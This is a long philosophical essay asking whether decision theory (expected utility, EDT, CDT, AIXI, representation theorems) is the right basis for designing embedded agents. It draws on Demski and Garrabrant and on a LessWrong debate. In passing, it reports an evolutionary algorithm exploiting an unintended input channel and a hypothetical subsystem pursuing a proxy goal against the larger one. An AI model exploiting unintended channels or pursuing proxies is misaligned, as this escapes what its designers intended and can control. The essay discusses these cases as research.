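# Whether decision theory is the right starting point for designing embedded agents

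## Decision theory and agents that are part of their world

Decision theory is the study of which option an agent should choose given its beliefs and values. An embedded agent is physically part of the world it models and acts on, and is smaller than that world. People and robots are embedded agents, as is any program whose hardware is in the world it acts on. Some researchers think that designing such an agent has to begin with decision theory. Others reply that decision theory presupposes belief, which they think is harder to explain.

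### Expected utility

Thoma's *Decision Theory*, a philosophical introduction to the subject, starts with someone wondering whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The acts are the things she can do. The states are ways the world might be that she cannot control, and an outcome is what she gets from an act in a given state. She has a credence in each state, a degree of belief written as a probability. She also assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is by her own values.

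| | Boat seaworthy (credence 0.5) | Boat not seaworthy (credence 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on a boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay in home town | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column comes from the expected-utility formula:

EU(A) = Σ p(S) · u(A, S)

The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all states S, of the credence in S times the utility of doing A in S. For going to sea, this is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Expected utility theory recommends the act with the highest total, so she should go to sea.

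The formula takes the credences and utilities as given and returns a ranking of acts. If her credence that the boat is seaworthy were 0.4, the boat would score 92 and she ought to stay at home, but the formula doesn't determine which of the two credences she should have had. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge in *Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Thoma's, that the theory they describe places few requirements on a rational agent and leaves others to say which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

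The table is an input too. Somebody has to list the acts and divide up the states before any calculation can start, and the boat table leaves out money, among other things. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made tables like this standard, wanted the states to cover everything that might matter to the agent, and called the result a "grand world" problem. No real agent works with a table that complete. As Thoma reports, the philosopher James Joyce allows people to use a coarser "small world" table if they have good reason to believe that it gives the same answer as the full one, which is another belief the agent must already have.

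The simple formula also ignores the effect that acts often have on states, because it uses the same credence in a state whatever the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely. So the formula needs the probability of S *if* the agent does A in place of p(S), and that "if" means something different in each of the two main theories.

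Evidential decision theory (EDT) calculates the expected utility of an act A using ordinary conditional probability: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S), where P(S | A) is P(S and A) divided by P(A). The agent picks the act it would most like to learn that it had performed.

Causal decision theory (CDT) defines the expected utility of an act A as EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) · u(A, S), where P(A > S) is the probability of the conditional "if A were performed, S would hold". The agent therefore considers what the act would cause and ignores what the act is only evidence for.

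Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write EDT as a function EDT(P, x), where P is the agent's credences and x is what it has observed. They write CDT as CDT(P, G, x), where G is a graph of what causes what. Utility is also an input to both, but it appears inside the expectation instead of being listed as an argument. They note that their equation for EDT does not address how to construct a consistent starting P, which may be hard if the agent has beliefs about its own actions. For the construction of G, they refer to Judea Pearl's work on inferring causes from data.

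The purpose of such an equation matters for design. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one can read their equation as a constraint on the agent's probabilities or as a procedure that a programmer could install in a machine, which would take P and x, compute a number for each act, and perform the act with the highest number. Thoma makes a related distinction between using expected utility to guide action and using it to judge action. An agent might choose exactly as the formula recommends without calculating anything, and might even do better by relying on rules of thumb.

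### Alexei, Emmy and AIXI

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains embeddedness with two characters. Demski and Garrabrant wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of advanced AI, and first published it as a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in October and November 2018. It surveys things they find confusing. LessWrong's *Embedded Agency* page calls the series the canonical explanation of the idea, but adds that the subject is not yet a fully formalised research agenda.

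Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

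Emmy, an embedded agent, is part of the world she is trying to improve. The action she will take is a fact about that world, and she has no function that takes her actions as input and returns their outcomes.

The formal model of Alexei is AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step, AIXI outputs an action and receives an observation and a reward. It treats every possible computer program as a possible model of its environment and discards those that conflict with what it has seen so far. Each remaining program gets the weight 2^(−length in bits), so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. For each available action, AIXI then calculates the total reward it can expect up to some horizon if it chooses as well as possible at every later step. It takes the action with the highest expected total.

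This is the expected-utility formula with programs as the states, their weights as the credences, and total reward as the utility. Once the programming language is fixed, the definition determines what AIXI does. But nobody can run it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm, since a computer could only approach its choices in the limit. Even so, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the upper bound on a standard measure of machine intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

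Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic". A dualistic agent is outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. AIXI considers only computable environments, but it is itself uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant defend studying models nobody would ever run, because such models help explain systems people do run. They object to AIXI because Emmy faces several problems of a different kind from the one AIXI solves, so a rough approximation to AIXI would not address them.

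They list four features that set embedded agents apart. First, embedded agents lack well-defined input and output channels. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) mentions a real system that used an input its designers hadn't intended. An evolutionary algorithm, set to produce a circuit that oscillates, instead turned the tracks on its motherboard into a crude radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Second, embedded agents are smaller than their environment. Bayesian reasoning starts from a large stock of hypotheses and rules them out as evidence arrives, but Emmy has no room in her head for even one hypothesis that describes her world in full detail. Third, she can reason about herself and improve herself, so she might change her own goals by mistake. Fourth, she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and those parts can work against one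 another.

### A robot and its copy

The Prisoner's Dilemma between identical players shows how these conditions affect choice. One robot is in a room with two buttons, C and D. A second robot running the same program is in another room with the same two buttons, and the robots cannot communicate. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use, each robot gets 2 if both press C and 1 if both press D. If they press different buttons, the one that pressed D gets 3 and the other gets 0.

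Standard optimisation methods look for the action a that maximises some function f(a), but here f(C) depends on whether the robot treats its copy's act as fixed. CDT holds the copy's act fixed, since neither robot's act causes the other's. If the robot has credence p that the copy presses C, then f(C) = 2p and f(D) = 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so D is better by one whatever p is. EDT lets the copy's act vary with the robot's own, because pressing C is conclusive evidence that the copy presses C. Then f(C) = 2 and f(D) = 1, so C is better. The physical facts are the same in both calculations, but the calculations differ in how much of the world they count as "what I do". Demski and Garrabrant say of their own version, in which Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2 run the same code, that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around oneself.

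Alexei doesn't have this problem because his game has a definite output for every button, including the ones he doesn't press, and no part of the game runs his program.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about which calculation is right, and many defend D. Soares and Fallenstein think the answer depends on what one can change. In their view, someone who can reprogram one robot after the copying should make it press D, but someone writing the program that both will run should not follow CDT. The problem also arises with an inexact copy. If the other robot matches the first one's choice nine times in ten, conditional probabilities still favour C, by 1.8 to 1.2. A good enough predictor can also take the place of the second robot, as in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a clear box that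 holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that one; otherwise she left it empty. With the 99 per cent accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, the opaque box alone is worth $990,000 by EDT's formula and the pair is worth $11,000 (the $999,000 in their text is an arithmetical slip). By CDT's formula the pair is always worth exactly $1,000 more, because the agent's choice can't change what is already in the opaque box.

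Even a robot with no copy and no predictor has some difficulty comparing its options. If it and its surroundings are deterministic, it will press one particular button, and a world where it presses the other is a world where its program produces an output that it does not produce. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of such hypothetical worlds existed. They also describe a more ordinary case, an agent that might overheat and for which some actions take more computing than others. The process of deciding then has its own effects, and a model that shows the agent's act as a single point with arrows coming out of it may lack the information needed to predict those effects.

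None of this looks hard to someone reading the problem on paper. Demski and Garrabrant think this is because the reader is in Alexei's position. Anyone who describes a decision problem and then asks how different agents would do in it has already divided the world into an agent and an environment where other agents could take its place. Demski and Garrabrant consider this division "most of the work".

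### Four subproblems

Demski and Garrabrant divide embedded agency into four subproblems and call one of them "decision theory". In this narrower sense, decision theory is the problem of what should replace "find the a that makes f(a) largest" when an agent optimises from inside the world and the world does not come as a function. One open question is how an agent should reason about the results of doing B when it can prove that it will do A.

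The second subproblem is embedded world models. A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what will happen in the world, and an embedded agent's model has to fit inside the agent, which is much smaller than the world. The model is also limited by how much the agent can compute. A standard Bayesian agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs, but an embedded agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions and still be able to work out only a tiny fraction of what follows from them.

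Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can preserve its goals when it builds a more capable successor or becomes one by learning. The agent has to trust the successor without being able to predict what it will do, much as a driver planning a route through a strange city trusts herself to work out the details on the way. Subsystem alignment is a similar problem within a single agent. An agent with a large goal may give part of the job to a subsystem whose only goal is, for example, to make money, and the subsystem may then propose plans that make money but wreck the larger goal.

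"Embedded Agency" warns against treating its subproblems as separate. It calls the underlying features "very entangled" and the subproblems parts of a single concept. Emmy, its example of an embedded agent, can improve herself because she is made of parts. Because the world is much larger than she is, it may contain copies of her, in which case she doesn't act on it through a single well-defined channel. The subproblems overlap too. A person who carries an umbrella to make it rain has chosen a bad proxy for his goal, which the paper counts as a delegation problem, but avoiding the mistake requires a sound account of what would happen if he acted differently, which is a problem in decision theory.

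Updateless decision theory (UDT) is Demski and Garrabrant's clearest case. A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible history of observations, and a UDT agent follows the policy that looked best by its prior, the credences it had before seeing any evidence. It does well against copies of itself and predictors. But its earlier self must have foreseen every situation it could end up in, and an agent smaller than its world will run into possibilities it had never considered. Demski and Garrabrant end their discussion of decision theory with this difficulty and go straight to world models.

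## The claim that decision theory assumes the hardest part

In the comments under a LessWrong post, people argued about whether decision theory or belief is the more basic problem. The post was about the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a machine of any level of intelligence could in principle have any goal. It claimed an exception for an AI that sets out to change the physical world. Such an AI is part of that world, so its world model has to include itself, and the post argued that this limits the goals it can have. The post also described a machine with one part that predicts and another that searches for plans, and how each might sabotage the other.

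### The exchange

A commenter objected to the whole approach, and wanted to ask how decision theory should work for embedded agents, "and then do what it recommends", instead of trying to engineer a powerful optimiser, meaning a system that steers the world towards its goal. On this view, a failed design is a thought experiment that helps show what decision theory is needed. The commenter also distrusted designs with labelled parts, because an agent that cares only about consequences has no reason to respect the boundaries its designer drew inside it, and would take apart its own world model if that looked like a good idea.

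This puzzled the author, because the commenter had also called decision theory "unclear for embedded agents", and they were discussing only embedded agents. The commenter replied that this was exactly the trouble. Decision theory, as the commenter used the term, is about desiderata, the conditions an agent design should meet. Until someone has sensible desiderata, designing an embedded optimiser "remains an ill-posed problem". Demski and Garrabrant begin *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* with a similar thought. Someone who wants to build a robot that can learn and pursue a goal in the real world faces a complicated engineering problem, but also has to work out what building such a robot even means.

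In another branch of the discussion, the author called decision theory "the wrong tool entirely" because it "takes as a given the hardest part of the problem". The commenter could not think what that part was and asked. The author reluctantly gave a short answer, saying that decision theory rests on Bayesian probability, which has holes because its concept of belief is poorly defined in physical terms. The commenter agreed that Bayesian probability is a hack that people should avoid if they can, but did not think that treating agent design as a question for decision theory involved using it, and pointed out that some decision theorists work with proofs and without probabilities.

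The author said that the objections deserved a separate post, and compared the gap between the two of them to the gap between a consequentialist and a Daoist. The LessWrong writer lsusr, who may be the same person, has elsewhere described "prior beliefs" as "an ontological mistake" that the rationalist movement made early on. That comment also gives no reasons. The objection is therefore only a few sentences long, and anyone who wants to test it has to work out the missing reasoning.

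### The argument in premises

One way to fill them in is this:

1. Decision theory ranks options by the agent's credences.
2. Nobody has said what a credence is in a physical agent inside the world that its credences are about.
3. Saying what it is would be the hardest part of designing an embedded agent.
4. So decision theory is the wrong tool for designing one.

*Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals* (Shaffer, 2008) uses an example from Savage that shows how much depends on the credences. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be bad. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The utilities below are Shaffer's, and p is the cook's credence that the sixth egg is good.

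| | Egg good | Egg bad | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 6 | 1 | 1 + 5p |
| Break into saucer | 4 | 3 | 3 + p |
| Throw away | 2 | 5 | 5 − 3p |

If p is 0.5, all three acts score 3.5 and the cook may do any of them. If p is 0.6, using the bowl scores highest, at 4. If p is 0.4, throwing the egg away scores highest, at 3.8.

Suppose the cook is a robot. Something about the robot has to make its credence 0.6 and not 0.4. A programmer could store the number 0.6 in its memory under the label "egg good", and the calculation would run. But the label is there for the programmer, and the machine would behave the same way if the label said something else. Many machines don't have a labelled number at all. Another reader of the post remarked that the AI models then in the news were masses of numerical weights, in which nobody had identified one part that models the world and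 another that pursues the goal.

Shaffer lists the basic assumptions of standard decision theory, including that a decision maker's beliefs about the states "can be represented by a unique probability measure". This assumption doesn't specify which facts about the decision maker make one measure the right representation rather than another.

Still, the second premise is too strong. According to LessWrong's introductory page *Bayesianism*, all Bayesians hold that probabilities are subjective degrees of belief, and they often express this concretely as willingness to bet. That is at least a proposal about what a credence is. The author's phrase, "poorly-defined", is more modest. The argument needs only the claim that existing definitions don't work for a physical agent inside its world.

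The author gives no reason for thinking that belief is the *hardest* part, and there are other candidates. Demski and Garrabrant said that dividing the world into an agent and an environment was most of the work. The omelette table also needs utilities, and saying what makes some state of the robot a preference for a larger omelette is no easier than saying what makes one a belief.

### What else the table assumes

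Shaffer thinks the serious gap is in the cook's knowledge of causes. The table assumes that breaking a good egg into the bowl leads to a six-egg omelette. Savage built in this kind of assumption by defining an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Shaffer replies that a cook can't learn the consequences of an act from a definition. Logic alone doesn't rule out that the sixth egg will fly away or turn the other eggs into gold. The cook needs credences in conditionals such as "if I broke this egg into the bowl and it was good, I would get a six-egg omelette". Causal decision theory relies on much the same kind of credence.

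An obvious proposal is to set the credence in "if A, then B" equal to the conditional probability P(B | A). The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1976 that this leads to absurdity. Let A be "I break the egg into the bowl" and B be "I get a six-egg omelette", and write A → B for the conditional. Suppose that the proposal holds for the cook's present credences and would still hold after the cook learned whether B is true. Then the credence in A → B would be 1 after learning B, and 0 after learning that B is false. The cook's present credence has to be the average of these two, weighted by how likely each discovery is:

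P(A → B) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not B) = P(B)

But under the proposal, P(A → B) also equals P(B | A). So P(B | A) = P(B), and breaking the egg into the bowl makes the omelette no more likely.

Shaffer also finds fault with the other proposals, and concludes that evidential and causal decision theory are both inadequate as models of deliberation. He thinks AI researchers would do better to look for approaches that are not decision-theoretic. He admits that this holds only if the problem of assigning these probabilities has no solution, and it may turn out to have one.

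Shaffer's conclusion is close to the LessWrong author's, but he bases it on a different missing input. We could have a complete account of what makes a state of the robot a credence and still not know what probability to give to conditionals about eggs. His argument therefore supports the suspicion that decision theory assumes too much, but it also gives some reason to doubt that belief is the hardest thing it assumes.

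### The missing premise

Even if the three premises are all true, the conclusion doesn't follow without another premise, roughly that a theory cannot help to explain what it presupposes.

As a general principle, that is false. Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance assumed that pea plants carry paired factors, one from each parent, but he could not say what the factors were made of. Biologists later noticed that chromosomes come in pairs and separate as his factors do. Because of the theory, they knew what to look for. The expected-utility formula might help in a similar way. Whatever physical state the robot's credence in the egg is, it should combine with the robot's goals so that the robot chooses the bowl when the credence is above 0.5 and throws the egg away when it is below. That requirement rules out many physical states, though it may leave more than one.

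A narrower version of the premise is more plausible. Another reader of the post suggested that a machine doesn't need a separate goal of keeping its world model accurate, because any difficult goal gives it a reason to improve its model of whatever bears on the task. The reader then saw that this couldn't work as stated, because the machine would already need a world model good enough to predict that learning would help. Breaking the egg into a saucer is a small example. It lets the cook check the egg, but to judge whether the check is worth the washing-up, the cook already needs some credence that the egg is good and some reason to think that a bad egg looks bad.

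An agent can use decision theory to decide which beliefs to improve, but not to get its first beliefs. This limits the agent, but it doesn't obviously limit the people designing it. They already have beliefs, whatever beliefs are, and can use decision theory to work out what the agent's beliefs would have to be like.

Another way to fill the gap is Shaffer's view that nobody can be obliged to follow a rule if they cannot supply the information it requires. If embedded agents could not have credences, the expected-utility formula would not apply to them. But the LessWrong author claimed only that belief is poorly defined, not that beliefs are impossible. An agent could have beliefs before anyone can define belief well, just as sailors steered by compasses for centuries before physicists could explain magnetism.

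Calling belief the "hardest" part adds little support to the conclusion that decision theory is the wrong tool. If presupposing belief disqualifies a theory, it does so whether belief is hard or easy to explain. Difficulty matters more for deciding what to work on first. Someone might accept that decision theory will eventually be needed and still want researchers to spend the next ten years on belief.

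The idea that action depends on belief is old. Shaffer says that philosophers have assumed since Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* that acting rationally (practical rationality) presupposes reasoning well about what is true (theoretical rationality). The classical approach to AI took over the same idea, he says, by having the machine deliberate before it acts. This supports the claim that decision theory depends on something outside itself, but it doesn't support giving up decision theory. Aristotle evidently didn't think it was a reason to leave practical questions alone, since he was writing a book about how to live. The old point is also about having *good* beliefs, while the author's complaint seems to be about what it takes for a machine to have any beliefs at all.

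### Senses of "decision theory"

The two people in the exchange don't mean the same thing by "decision theory", and the commenter doesn't always mean the same thing either.

In the narrowest sense, decision theory is a choice rule like EDT or CDT, which takes credences and utilities and returns an act. Shaffer notes that people have used decision theory to describe and guide human choices, and that AI researchers have also used it as a formal system for building artificial agents. A builder who uses it this way has to get the credences from somewhere. The author's remark that decision theory rests on Bayesian probability fits the choice rule well.

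When pressed, the commenter said they meant the study of desiderata. One desideratum might be that two robots running the same program in the Prisoner's Dilemma should get 2 each rather than 1 each. This is a condition on the program that doesn't mention credences, and someone can state it before having any idea how to write a program that meets it.

At other times the commenter seems to mean a full theory of how an agent inside its world should think and act. Nobody can "do what it recommends" if the theory is only a list of conditions, since the conditions might conflict or be impossible to meet. To make recommendations, a theory would have to cover the agent's world model as well as its choices. Demski and Garrabrant address a subject this broad, though they call only one of its four parts decision theory. A full theory can't simply assume belief, because belief is part of its subject.

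### Questions about belief

"Belief" is just as hard to define, as the robot cook shows. An engineer could have a complete description of the robot's circuits, know what each one will do, and still ask which facts about them make it true that the robot is 60 per cent confident in the egg. This is the question of what makes a physical state a belief. The author's complaint that belief is poorly defined "in embedded material terms" seems closest to this question.

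Even if everyone agreed on which states of the robot are its credences, those credences might still be wildly wrong or contradict one another. Whether something inside the world can have accurate and coherent beliefs about it is therefore a separate question, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss under the heading of embedded world models. According to LessWrong's *Embedded Agency* page, Bayesianism and Solomonoff induction, the simplicity-weighted forecasting that AIXI uses, both implicitly separate the agent from the things it has beliefs about. Someone could develop an account of accurate beliefs that avoids this separation without explaining what a belief is.

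The robot may also have beliefs about what it will do, and these create a problem that its beliefs about eggs don't. EDT calculates conditional probabilities by dividing by the probability of the act. If the robot is already certain that it will throw the egg away, the probability that it uses the bowl is zero, so the division is undefined and the robot can't evaluate that option with this formula. This raises the question of what beliefs about one's own choice must be like to help in making it.

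### Where the two sides disagree

The author says decision theory is the wrong tool because it takes belief for granted. The commenter says decision theory is the right frame for designing agents and doesn't include Bayesian probability. Whether these views contradict each other depends on what each term means.

| | What makes a state a belief | Accurate, coherent beliefs about one's own world | Beliefs about one's own choice |
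|---|---|---|---|
| Choice rule | Talking past each other | Talking past each other | Talking past each other |
| Study of desiderata | Contradiction | Contradiction if accuracy is only assumed | Contradiction |
| Full theory | Talking past each other | Talking past each other | Talking past each other |

If decision theory is a choice rule, the author is right that it needs credences and doesn't explain them, whichever question about belief one asks. But the commenter never proposed installing a formula in a machine and didn't want to defend Bayesian probability.

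If "decision theory" means a full theory of embedded rationality, the author is in effect complaining that nobody has finished it. The commenter had already said that there was no clear answer to what decision theory for embedded agents should be. But the commenter would then be wrong to leave belief out, since a theory of how an embedded agent should think has to cover its beliefs.

The real disagreement is over desiderata. The commenter has a much stronger case on beliefs about one's own choice, because self-reference is one of the difficulties the commenter wants decision theorists to study. Decision theorists who study it are not taking it for granted.

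Accuracy is less clear-cut. Requiring the robot to know every fact about its kitchen would be useless, because it can't store them all. Setting sensible desiderata for a small agent therefore requires finding out how accurate its beliefs could be. The author could fairly say that this brings belief back in. The commenter could answer that belief is now something to investigate, and that stating the desiderata is a way of investigating it.

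The remaining question, on which the two positions directly conflict, is what makes a physical state a belief. The commenter's position requires that sensible desiderata can be stated without answering it. Sometimes they can. The condition about the two robots mentions a program, two buttons and some payoffs, and an observer could check it by running the program twice. Conditions that depend on what information the agent had are harder to state. Suppose that the robot throws away a good egg because the box had the wrong date on it. The result is bad, but the robot may have chosen well. The usual excuse is that it acted sensibly given what it believed, but nobody can apply that standard to a machine without some way of telling what the machine believes.

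The commenter could try to do without that standard. A designer might compare programs by how well each would do across the kitchens where the robot could end up, giving more weight to common kinds of kitchen. A program that trusts the date on the box would probably do well on that test, since most dates are right and one misprinted box would count little against it. This assessment doesn't use the robot's credences, but it still depends on the designer's, because the designer has to judge which kitchens are common.

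## Defining belief by choice, and beliefs about one's own choice

Decision theorists answer the complaint that they take belief for granted by saying that their theory defines it. On this view, the robot cook has credence 0.6 in the egg because of the choices it is disposed to make. Someone who knew all the robot's preferences could work out its credences from them without having to identify which of its circuits is the belief.

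### From preferences to credences

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, explained how this could work in an essay published in 1931. Suppose an agent cares how a coin lands only because of what she gets as a result. She can have a holiday if it lands heads and a parking fine if it lands tails, or the other way round. If she is indifferent between these two gambles, her credence in heads must be 0.5. We can now use the coin to measure her utilities. Call the fine 0 and the holiday 10. If she is indifferent between some other outcome and either gamble, that outcome is worth 5. Coin tosses between outcomes already measured fill in the rest of the scale. We can then use her utilities to find her other credences. If she is indifferent between something worth 6 and a gamble that gives her 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, her credence in rain is 0.6.

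Savage turned this idea into a theorem. He starts with an agent's preferences among acts, counting every function from states to outcomes as an act, and lays down axioms for those preferences. One requires them to be transitive, so that if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h. Another requires that if two acts have the same outcomes whenever it rains, her preference between them depends only on their outcomes when it's dry. If her preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is exactly one set of credences, and one utility scale apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that she prefers f to g exactly when EU(f) is greater than EU(g). Decision theorists call a result like this a representation theorem. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) says that Savage found a way to measure belief and desire from very idealised behaviour.

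The theorem guarantees only that somebody could *describe* the agent as maximising expected utility. To answer the LessWrong author, the decision theorist needs the stronger claim that having a credence is nothing more than having preferences that fit the description. According to Buchak's (2009) review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez objects to a similar view of utility, on which utility only measures preference and an agent's choices reveal what it prefers. He argues that utility in that sense can't explain what caused the agent to choose as it did. The same seems true of credence. If the robot's confidence in the egg is just a pattern in its choices, then "it used the bowl because it was confident" doesn't identify a cause. That matters to someone building the robot, because she is trying to produce that pattern and wants to know what would cause it.

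### Different credences, identical choices

The claim that preferences fix the credences also has a problem. Suppose two robots have to decide whether to take an umbrella. The first stores a credence of 0.5 in rain, and the second stores 0.25. The second robot's utilities are twice the first's for every outcome in rain and two-thirds of the first's for every outcome in dry weather.

| | Utility in rain | Utility if dry | Expected utility |
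|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain 0.5: take umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Credence in rain 0.5: leave umbrella | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Credence in rain 0.25: take umbrella | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Credence in rain 0.25: leave umbrella | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

The robots' expected utilities match, and they would match for any other act too, because 0.25 × 2 and 0.75 × 2/3 are both 0.5. No bet on the weather would therefore distinguish the robots, and neither would new evidence. Suppose dark clouds are twice as likely before rain as before dry weather, and both robots see some and update by Bayes' rule. Their credences in rain rise to 2/3 and 0.4. Taking the umbrella now scores 6 against 3 for one robot and 7.2 against 3.6 for the other, so both still prefer to take it.

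Savage gets a unique answer because he assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. For the robot with credence 0.5, staying dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 6 whether or not it rains. For the other robot, it has a utility of 12 in rain and 4 in dry weather, which violates the assumption. Savage's theorem would therefore assign both robots a credence of 0.5.

It's hard to see what justifies this. One of Savage's axioms requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, but doubling all the utilities in rain doesn't change their order, so both robots satisfy it. An agent could simply care more about everything when it rains, and no one could tell from its choices. A defender could reply that there is then no fact about which credence is right, and that 0.5 is a convenient convention. But if rain comes on half of such days, one robot has stored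 an accurate forecast and the other hasn't. Anyone who thinks this means the robots have different beliefs has to find the difference somewhere other than in the robots' choices.

Another response is to describe the outcomes more fully. Perhaps "dry in the rain" and "dry under a clear sky" are different outcomes, and we shouldn't expect them to have the same utility. But Savage's theorem would then require the agent to have a preference about an act that leaves it dry in the rain on a day when it isn't raining.

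### Preferences about impossible acts

Savage already needs many such preferences, because his agent must rank every function from states to outcomes. With only ten states and ten outcomes, there are ten billion functions. An agent that considered one per second would take more than 300 years to consider them all. In Savage's full theory, there are infinitely many.

A robot could avoid this by using a rule that generates a preference between any two acts on demand. The obvious rule is the expected-utility formula, with some credences stored in memory. But then the robot has its preferences because of its credences, when the definition was supposed to define credences in terms of preferences.

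Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who developed a rival theory, objected to the content of Savage's acts as well as their number. In Herrmann's version of the objection, one such act leads to nuclear war if it rains tomorrow and to peace if it doesn't. To take this act seriously, the agent would have to change her mind about what causes wars and perhaps about the weather. The preference she reports would then reflect her new credences instead of the old ones it was meant to measure.

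A more modest definition would use only the preferences that an agent actually has. If the robot cook prefers the bowl to the saucer and the bin, and its utilities are those in the omelette table, then its credence in a good egg is above 0.5. That is useful, but the credence could still be any value above 0.5, and the inference assumes the utilities are already known.

### Betting on one's own act

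Betting on rain doesn't affect the rain, but an agent's bet on what it will do next can affect what it does. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) examines whether an agent can treat an act as a live option while assigning a probability to doing it. Levi argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that it shouldn't.

Suppose the robot is choosing between the bowl and the bin and slightly prefers the bowl. Someone offers it a ticket worth 1 unit of utility if it uses the bowl and nothing otherwise. At a price of 0.99, the robot can buy the ticket, use the bowl and come out 0.01 ahead. The same reasoning works at any price below 1, so the robot's fair price is 1. If its credence is its fair betting rate, the robot must be certain that it will use the bowl.

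Levi adds that an agent who is deliberating must regard every option as a serious possibility. The certain robot doesn't regard the bin as one, so the bowl is its only option and there is nothing for a principle of rational choice to rule out. Since the argument applies to any decision, such principles would never rule anything out. To avoid this, Levi says that deliberating agents should have no credences about which of their options they will take. He thinks an agent could coherently have such credences, but they would be useless unless they fixed its betting rates, and in that case they would cause the problem just described.

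Wolfgang Spohn reached a similar conclusion in 1977 by a different argument, which Herrmann quotes along with a reconstruction by Wlodek Rabinowicz. Suppose using the bowl is worth 4 to the robot and using the bin is worth 6. The robot will take a bet on the bowl if the net gain is more than 2, because it can then use the bowl and do better than it would with the bin. So it will pay 1 for a ticket that pays 4 if it uses the bowl, and 97 for one that pays 100. Buying the second ticket would ordinarily suggest a credence of at least 0.97 that it will use the bowl. But the robot won't pay 1 for a ticket that pays 2, which would suggest a credence of at most 0.5. Its choice depends on the net gain rather than the odds, so the odds it accepts can't reveal a credence.

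Rabinowicz replies that offering the bet changes what the agent is likely to do. Before the offer, the robot might rightly think it unlikely that it will use the bowl. The bet makes the bowl more attractive, so the robot's credence that it will use the bowl goes up. Hájek makes the same reply, according to Herrmann, and in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) he also attacks Levi's argument based on the purpose of principles of choice. An agent may doubt that it will choose rationally. Even if it is sure that it will, it may need time to work out which option is rational, and an agent that sees the answer at once doesn't deliberate at all.

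That last reply works especially well for embedded agents, which have limited computing power and need time to think. Levi's argument fits an agent that has finished thinking. James Joyce had already given him a similar answer in 2002, arguing that a high credence after the decision doesn't show what the agent's credence was during deliberation.

Hájek also points out that the ban would extend to some credences about other people's choices. Suppose I'm certain that my twin, who faces the same decision, will choose as I do. If I had a credence about his choice, I would have the same credence about mine, so Levi would have to forbid both. The robot in the Prisoner's Dilemma could therefore have no credence about which button its copy will press while it is deliberating. It could have one beforehand, lose it when deliberation starts and regain it afterwards, without getting any evidence about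 the copy.

Levi accepts large consequences of this kind, concluding that Newcomb's problem, as usually set up, is not a proper decision problem, because its probabilities imply a probability for the agent's own choice. For someone designing agents that may have copies, giving up the link between credence and betting seems better. But those who wanted to define belief by choice relied on that link. If Rabinowicz and Hájek are right, an agent can have credences about its own acts that its betting doesn't reveal.

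### Jeffrey's theory

Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) does not use bets. It treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions and gives each of them both a credence and a utility, whereas Savage keeps the three apart and gives credences only to states. For the robot, "I use the bowl" is a proposition just like "the egg is good". An act differs from other propositions only in being "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases".

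To get the utility of a proposition A, Jeffrey uses EDT's formula, with each S now standing for one way A could be true:

U(A) = Σ P(S | A) · U(A and S)

The result measures how much the agent would welcome the news that A is true. The agent ranks propositions it can build with "and", "or" and "not" instead of ranking functions, and it never has to imagine that rain causes war.

Herrmann uses one of Jeffrey's examples to show that the change matters. I would rather receive a billion dollars next week than have fine weather. But I would much rather hear "nuclear war or fine weather" than "nuclear war or a billion dollars". Fine weather is quite likely, so the first probably means fine weather. Nobody is likely to send me a billion dollars, so the second probably means war. In Savage's theory, the agent can consider two acts that make war equally likely, and she has to prefer the one that gives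 her the money if there is no war.

The same feature lets Jeffrey recover credences from preferences. Suppose A and B are each worth 0 to an agent, C is worth 10, and no two of them can be true together. Her credences are 0.2 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.2 in C. Then "A or C" is worth 5 to her and "B or C" is worth 4, because C makes up a smaller share of the probability of "B or C". If she were indifferent between the two, A and B would have to be equally probable. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for preferences like these.

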